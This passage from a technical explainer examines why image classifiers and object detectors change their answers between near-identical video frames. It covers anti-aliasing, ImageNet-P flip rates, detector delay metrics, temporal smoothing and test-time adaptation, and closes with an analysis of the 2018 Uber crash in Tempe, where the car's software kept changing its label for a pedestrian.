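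|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% → 56.6% | 78.2% → 82.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% → 72.3% | 88.5% → 90.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% → 72.5% | 86.5% → 87.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 88.8% → 90.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% → 77.0% | 89.2% → 91.3% |

Blurring removes information, so the small gains in accuracy surprised Zhang. Blurring also improved consistency, but ResNet-50 still gave different answers to the two crops of a picture 8.7% of the time, down from 10.8%, so about four-fifths of the inconsistency remained.

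Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own procedures and got similar results. A one-pixel shift still changed the networks' answer about 15% of the time on small photographs with a border, and up to 20% of the time on the least typical crops.

They trace the inconsistency that remains after blurring to the non-linear steps between layers, which set small values to zero. For example, two rows of seven values could be all zeros except for a single 1, in fourth place in one row and third place in the other. Blurring both with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8. If the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the rows become (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0), and the totals that the blur had made equal are now 0 and 6.

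*Frequency Pooling* (2021) likewise argues that Zhang's pooling reduces aliasing without removing it. It proposes a replacement and proves that the replacement's output moves exactly with its input, but adds that this property may fail when a network uses several such layers, as real networks do.

A network that never subsamples avoids the problem entirely. Azulay and Weiss trained two AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, and the prediction of the one without subsampling stayed the same after every shift. But removing subsampling takes too much computation for larger images. Zhang estimates that the later layers would need 4 to 256 times as much, whereas the widest blur tested on CIFAR-10 adds about 12% to the running time.

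Networks don't learn the blur through ordinary training. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of a five-value blur on CIFAR-10, accuracy held steady but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Zhang's explanation is that ordinary training rewards correct answers but doesn't explicitly reward treating shifted pictures the same.

The sampling argument also applies to transformers. The large CLIP model, for example, starts by cutting the image into a fixed grid of patches 14 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. The design therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer after a shift, although training may make up for much of this. According to the subtitle of *Lost in Translation* (2024), modern neural networks still struggle with small, realistic image transformations. The design alone doesn't show how often a given network will change its answer, so each new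 transformer needs its own measurement.

### Simulated clips

ImageNet-P, the set of simulated clips by Hendrycks and Dietterich, covers ten kinds of gradual change, including noise, blur, snow, brightness, rotation and scale. For m clips of n frames each, a network's flip probability is

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) in clip i],

where j runs from 2 to n and the bracket counts 1 if the predicted class differs from that of the previous frame and 0 if it doesn't. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, they compare each frame with the clean picture instead. They then divide each flip probability by AlexNet's and average over the ten kinds, so that AlexNet scores 100.

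On this scale ResNet-18 scores 72.8, VGG-19 66.9, ResNet-50 58.0 and ResNeXt-101 43.2. Larger and more accurate networks are mostly steadier, but VGG-19 is slightly steadier than ResNet-50 on sliding pictures even though it makes more errors on ImageNet. After noise, changes of scale cause the most inconsistency. ResNet-18 changes its prediction on 15.6% of the steps in clips where the picture grows or shrinks.

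In Zhang's tests, the five-value blur lowered ResNet-50's average flip probability from 7.9% to 6.9%. It cut flips by 22% on sliding pictures, by about 17% under rotation and scaling, and by about 12% under noise, but flips under brightness changes rose by 4%. This pattern fits the sampling account, since a blur that deals with position wouldn't be expected to help with brightness.

Other methods gave mixed results. Stability training lowered ResNet-50's score only from 58 to 57. Adversarial logit pairing reduced a ResNet-50's flip probability by 41% on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes and smaller pictures. Its benefit for ordinary small changes was a surprise, because attackers had already found ways round it as a defence against adversarial examples. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) also reports a significant improvement on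 ImageNet-P, which is consistent with EfficientNet-L2's steadiness on real video.

The ImageNet-P results help explain why the 27 anti-aliased networks tested by Taori and colleagues don't stand out on the video benchmarks. Even on the generous assumption that all of ResNet-50's flicker came from shifts and the blur prevented 22% of it, the network's pm-10 accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust would rise only from 52.5% to about 55.5%. With the average reduction of 13% over all kinds of change, it would rise to about 54.2%. Both estimates assume that errors start at a constant rate. A gain of two or three points is within the uncertainty for a single network on that benchmark, so the video results are compatible with a modest effect of subsampling and rule out only a large one.

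### Neighbouring frames are far apart in pixels

Gu and colleagues measured the difference between neighbouring frames by the pixel that changes most, and most of the differences were far outside the limits used in adversarial training. This measure exaggerates how much the frames differ, because it records only the largest change among the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture. A single pixel on the edge of a moving object can determine the result while nearly everything else stays the same.

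Gu and colleagues also looked only at pairs in which the model got the first frame right and the second wrong, and reported that under 0.01% of these fell within the usual adversarial limit of 16 brightness levels. If these pairs came from their sample of 10,000 frame pairs, the researchers must have found none within the limit, since one pair would be 0.01% of the whole sample. If about 2% of the sample failed, there were about 200 failures, and finding none among 200 is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.5%. The result supports the conclusion that video failures mostly lie outside the adversarial range, but not a figure as precise as 0.01%.

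Adversarial training nevertheless makes networks more consistent across video frames than other networks of similar accuracy. Few of the failures on video involve changes small enough to fall within the range the training protects against, so that protection can't directly explain the improvement. The improvement must come from something that carries over to larger changes.

Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness to adversarial attacks with effective robustness on other tests, across the non-standard models in their testbed. The correlation was 0.84 for pm-10 accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 on YTBB-Robust. For accuracy on the anchor frames alone it was 0.30 and 0.35, and for the new photographs of ImageNetV2 it was close to zero. Resistance to attack is thus associated with keeping the same answer across similar pictures, but has little to do with recognising new ones.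 The gain from adversarial logit pairing on simulated clips is consistent with this.

The reason adversarial training also helps across video frames is still conjecture. It may make a network's scores depend less on fine detail, so that they change more slowly between frames even when individual pixels change a lot. Such a network would also be less affected by aliasing, which the blur in Zhang's method reduces by removing the same detail. One could test this by sorting frame pairs by pixel distance and checking whether adversarially trained networks keep their advantage at large distances.

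### Can synthetic changes stand in for video?

Gu and colleagues suggest that colour changes could replace video tests, but Taori and colleagues found that colour changes predict robustness on video only weakly. The table compares the correlations in the two studies.

| Synthetic change | Gu and colleagues, YouTube frames | Taori and colleagues, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Taori and colleagues, YTBB-Robust |
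|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 0.97 | not listed | not listed |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Hue | 0.95 | not listed | not listed |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The image changes rank in almost the opposite order as predictors in the two studies. Colour changes are among the best predictors in one study, where JPEG compression is weak, and among the worst in the other, where JPEG compression is strong.

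Taori and colleagues give two possible reasons. Gu and colleagues didn't control for accuracy, and they used unreviewed frames.

Accuracy alone could produce most of the high correlations. If two scores each correlate with accuracy at 0.97, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate at about 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94. Taori and colleagues remove this effect by correlating effective robustness instead. Their saturation-trained network, which was no steadier on video, is more direct evidence because it shows the effect of deliberately improving the proxy.

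The choice of models also matters, though Taori and colleagues don't list it among their reasons. Gu and colleagues compared ordinary networks of different designs, whereas Taori and colleagues left the standard models out of their correlations, so a large part of what remained was networks with some robustness training. A few adversarially trained networks that are steady on video, resist noise and JPEG damage, and do poorly at low contrast could produce much of the pattern in the last two columns. The correlations would then describe one family of networks and be little help in choosing a synthetic test for an ordinary one. JPEG compression had a correlation of 0.80, yet the ResNet-50 that Shankar and colleagues trained on JPEG-compressed photographs had no smaller drop on video.

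Small shifts remain the most promising proxy because they had the highest correlation in the earlier study and have a known mechanism. Taori and colleagues' correlation table doesn't include them, so nobody has checked in that testbed whether the correlation holds after correcting for accuracy. The nearest entry is a distortion that stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, which correlates with pm-10 accuracy at 0.75 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.63 on YTBB-Robust.

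## Object detectors and systems that process live video

Cars and security cameras often have to locate objects as well as name them, which requires an object detector. Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They left out YTBB-Robust because its YouTube footage has labelled boxes for only one frame per second.

### How accuracy is measured for detectors

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the labelled box enough. Testers measure overlap by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap, and the threshold for a correct box is often 0.5.

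To score a detector on one class, a tester ranks its boxes for that class from most to least confident and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) averages the precision over levels of recall. Suppose a test contains two foxes and the detector outputs three fox boxes, of which the first and third in the ranking are correct. Precision is 100% when the first fox is found and 67% when the second is found, so AP is about 83%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

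For the worst-frame version, Shankar and colleagues replace each anchor with the similar frame on which the detector has the lowest AP, then compute mAP on the chosen frames. Unlike pm-10 accuracy for classifiers, this mAP isn't a share of videos, so a drop of 14 points doesn't mean that the detector failed on 14% of them.

They also scored localisation, in which the detector has to find the object but not name it. Faster R-CNN and R-FCN are two widely used detector designs, each built around a ResNet.

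| Detector | Task | Original mAP | Worst-frame mAP | Drop in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Detection | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 22% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Localisation | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 | 16% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Detection | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 20% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Localisation | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 | 15% |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Detection | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 | 20% |
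| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Localisation | 80.9 | 70.3 | 10.6 | 13% |

The R-FCN scores come from a smaller set of videos, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that the drop is no smaller when detectors are scored only on localisation, and that small changes between frames therefore cause errors in both naming and locating objects. They are clearly right that the changes cause both kinds of error, since every detector lost more than 10 points on localisation alone. But their claim that the drop is no smaller is a little too strong. The share of mAP lost is a quarter to a third smaller when the class is ignored, so wrong names account for some of the loss.

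Missing or misplaced boxes are harder to repair than wrong labels. If only the label changes, a program can keep the one from the previous frame, but if the box disappears, it also has to guess where the object went.

### Smoothing predictions over time

The simplest remedy for flicker is a majority vote. For each frame of a recording, a program can take the labels of that frame, the ten before it and the ten after it, and keep the most common one. This corrects an isolated run of up to ten wrong frames. But in the rough calculation for the fine-tuned ResNet-152, runs of errors lasted about 19 frames on average, and only about four in ten would be short enough for the vote to correct.

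On live video, the ten later frames don't exist yet. A program can wait for them, which takes a third of a second at 30 frames per second, or it can vote over the latest 21 frames instead. But if a fox replaces a dog in front of the camera, "dog" keeps its majority until eleven fox frames have arrived, so the correct label is still ten frames late. A car at 45 miles per hour travels almost seven metres in that time. A shorter window reduces the delay but corrects fewer errors.

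*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a more flexible kind of smoothing. The method learns from the stream how often each class follows each other class, and combines these rates with the model's scores for the current frame, without using later frames. However, a filter that has learned that dogs nearly always follow dogs would need stronger evidence to label the first frame of a fox correctly.

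### Linking boxes and combining features

Tracking links boxes in successive frames into a record of one object over time. A tracker can use a confident detection in one frame to support a weak one in another. In a recording, a clear view late in the track can support a weak detection from a blurred view at the start. A live tracker can't use later frames, so it helps least when an object has just appeared.

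Instead of repairing a detector's output, engineers can combine information before the detector makes its decision. *Flow-Guided Feature Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (2017) describes a method that works in four steps:

1. A network computes features, the internal description from which a detector predicts boxes, for each frame.
2. A second network estimates how the picture moved between the current frame and each of the ten frames before and after it.
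3. The method shifts the neighbours' features to match the current frame, then averages them all, with more weight on those that resemble the current frame's features.
4. The detector predicts boxes from the average.

On the ImageNet-Vid validation videos, a weighted average of features from several frames, aligned using a motion estimate, raised the mAP of an R-FCN detector from 73.4 to 76.3. For fast-moving objects, mAP rose more, from 51.4 to 57.6. Simple averaging without the motion estimate or the weights lowered mAP to 72.0, because it mixed features from different places in the picture. Adding Seq-NMS, which links boxes across frames, to the full method raised mAP to 78.4.

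The improvement adds delay in two ways. Processing took 733 milliseconds per frame instead of 288 on the graphics card used in 2017, although a faster version took 356 and lost about one point of mAP. A newer card would shorten the processing, but the system would still have to wait for ten future frames, which takes 333 milliseconds at 30 frames per second.

Using fewer frames gives a better trade-off between accuracy and delay. With a ResNet-50 inside the detector, mAP was 70.6 for one frame, 72.3 for five and 74.0 for 21. Five frames give half the gain of 21, and the detector waits for only two future frames, or 67 milliseconds. These scores average over all frames, so they don't show how much the method would raise worst-frame mAP.

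### Higher accuracy but later detection

Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured how late such methods detect objects by counting the frames between an object's appearance and its first detection, up to a maximum of 30. A detector could avoid all delay by reporting objects everywhere, so they measured the delay at six fixed rates of false alarms and combined these into one average. The test used 120 clips in which at least one object appears after the first frame.

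Altering the output of an ordinary R-FCN detector showed that mAP does not measure detection delay. Deleting the first five detections of every object lowered the mAP only from 0.64 to 0.63, but raised the average delay from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. Raising the confidence of detections that came 20 or more frames after an object appeared increased the mAP to 0.70 but barely changed the delay.

The same pattern appeared in real methods. Deep feature flow computes full features on occasional key frames and uses estimated motion to carry them over to the frames in between. With one key frame in ten, its mAP was 0.613, compared with 0.567 for an R-FCN given only half of the usual training. Despite its much higher mAP, it took slightly longer to detect objects, with an average delay of 11.6 frames compared with 11.2, a difference of about 13 milliseconds.

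Mao and colleagues also found that flow-guided feature aggregation improves mAP but increases detection delay. A likely reason is that a new object is missing from the earlier frames, so averaging their features with the current frame's weakens the evidence for it.

Their measure doesn't include the time a computer needs to process a frame. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) includes it by comparing the latest available output with the true scene at every moment. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) gives the example of a detector that finishes the first frame only when the third arrives. The tester compares its output with the third frame, and the detector skips the second. At 30 frames per second, a detector that takes 288 milliseconds per frame is almost nine frames behind. Leaving the computer idle for a moment can even help, because starting on an old frame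 just before a new one arrives delays the next result.

### Updating the model during the video

Smoothing and feature aggregation do not change the network's weights, but test-time adaptation adjusts the model to incoming footage during use, without labels.

*Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) gives the network a second task that needs no labels. The method hides most of each new frame, typically 80%, and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden parts. The updated network then does its main task on the whole frame. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) uses the same reconstruction task on long videos.

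These updates require backpropagation, a slow calculation that works out how to change each weight. More recent work tries to reduce this computation. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps CLIP fixed and updates only a small added layer, although its tests cover recognizing actions rather than objects. *Bayesian Test-time Adaptation for Object Recognition and Detection with Vision-language Models* (2025) avoids backpropagation and works for both a classifier and a detector. Detectors have had less attention than classifiers, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection in unfamiliar conditions, describes adaptation for them as barely explored.

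Speed also affects how well adaptation works. *Tempora* (2026) points out that most tests let a method finish adapting before the next batch of images arrives. With a time limit, a method can miss batches, deliver predictions too late or adapt in a way that makes the model worse.

Adaptation mainly addresses footage that differs from the training data, such as video from a new camera. It could reduce flicker by making the model more accurate, but updating the weights on every frame could also add flicker, because identical frames might then get different scores. Testing this would require measuring pm-10 accuracy on the same videos with and without adaptation.

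### The fatal crash in Tempe

In the introduction to the ICCV paper, Shankar and colleagues write that flickering classifications have "reportedly led to fatal autonomous vehicle collisions", a claim that is not in the introduction to the 2019 version. They cite a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It covers one collision, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

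The software's label for her changed repeatedly as the car approached. The report's timeline lists the sensor behind each label. Lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar uses radio waves.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Standing still |
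| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels changed over 4.4 seconds, and none of them was "pedestrian". The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving sideways, towards the car's path. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a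 crosswalk.

Uber had also built in a delay to guard against false alarms. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to act. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the maximum braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash.

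The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB did not include the changing labels in its statement of probable cause, but in a separate finding it criticised Uber for not managing the risk that its software would fail to classify a pedestrian and predict her path. The report supports the claim that unstable labels contributed to the software's failure, but not that they caused the death on their own.

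### How far the crash resembles flicker on camera frames

As in the benchmarks, the software changed its label for one object while a person would have seen the same woman throughout. The case is otherwise quite different, since the listed labels came from radar and lidar, not photographs. The software also used cameras, so their data may have contributed, but the woman becomes visible in the recordings from two forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before impact, after most of the label changes had happened.

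The time scale also differs. The labels in Tempe changed over several seconds as the car travelled more than 80 metres, so the sensor readings changed considerably, unlike the reviewed frames in a similarity set.

The usual flicker scores would also have missed this failure, because they only measure how often a correct label becomes wrong, and the software was wrong from the start. A count of label changes, like the flip probability used for simulated clips, would have detected it.

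Uber changed the software after the crash so that it keeps an object's past positions when the label changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber reran the recorded sensor data with software from September 2018. Uber said the new version would have recognised the pedestrian about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the test itself. The new version also had several other changes, so the result can't show how much difference the saved positions made.

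### From frame scores to system failures

Classifier benchmarks score each frame's label in isolation, but the effect of those labels depends on the rest of the system. The same sequence of labels could be harmless in a car whose tracker keeps a record of an object's movement and dangerous in one whose tracker discards it. Streaming accuracy comes closer to real use because it counts delay as error, but it still measures how well the system describes the scene rather than whether the car brakes correctly.

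Shankar et al., Gu et al. and Taori et al. tested models in isolation, so their results can't show how many wrong actions a 15-point drop in accuracy would cause. Researchers could measure this by running two classifiers with the same original accuracy but different pm-10 accuracies in the same driving simulator. If the tracker, planning software and traffic stayed the same, any difference in unnecessary braking or collisions would come from the classifiers. Repeating the test with a tracker that keeps an object's history and one that discards it would show how much of the harm better tracking can prevent without a steadier classifier.
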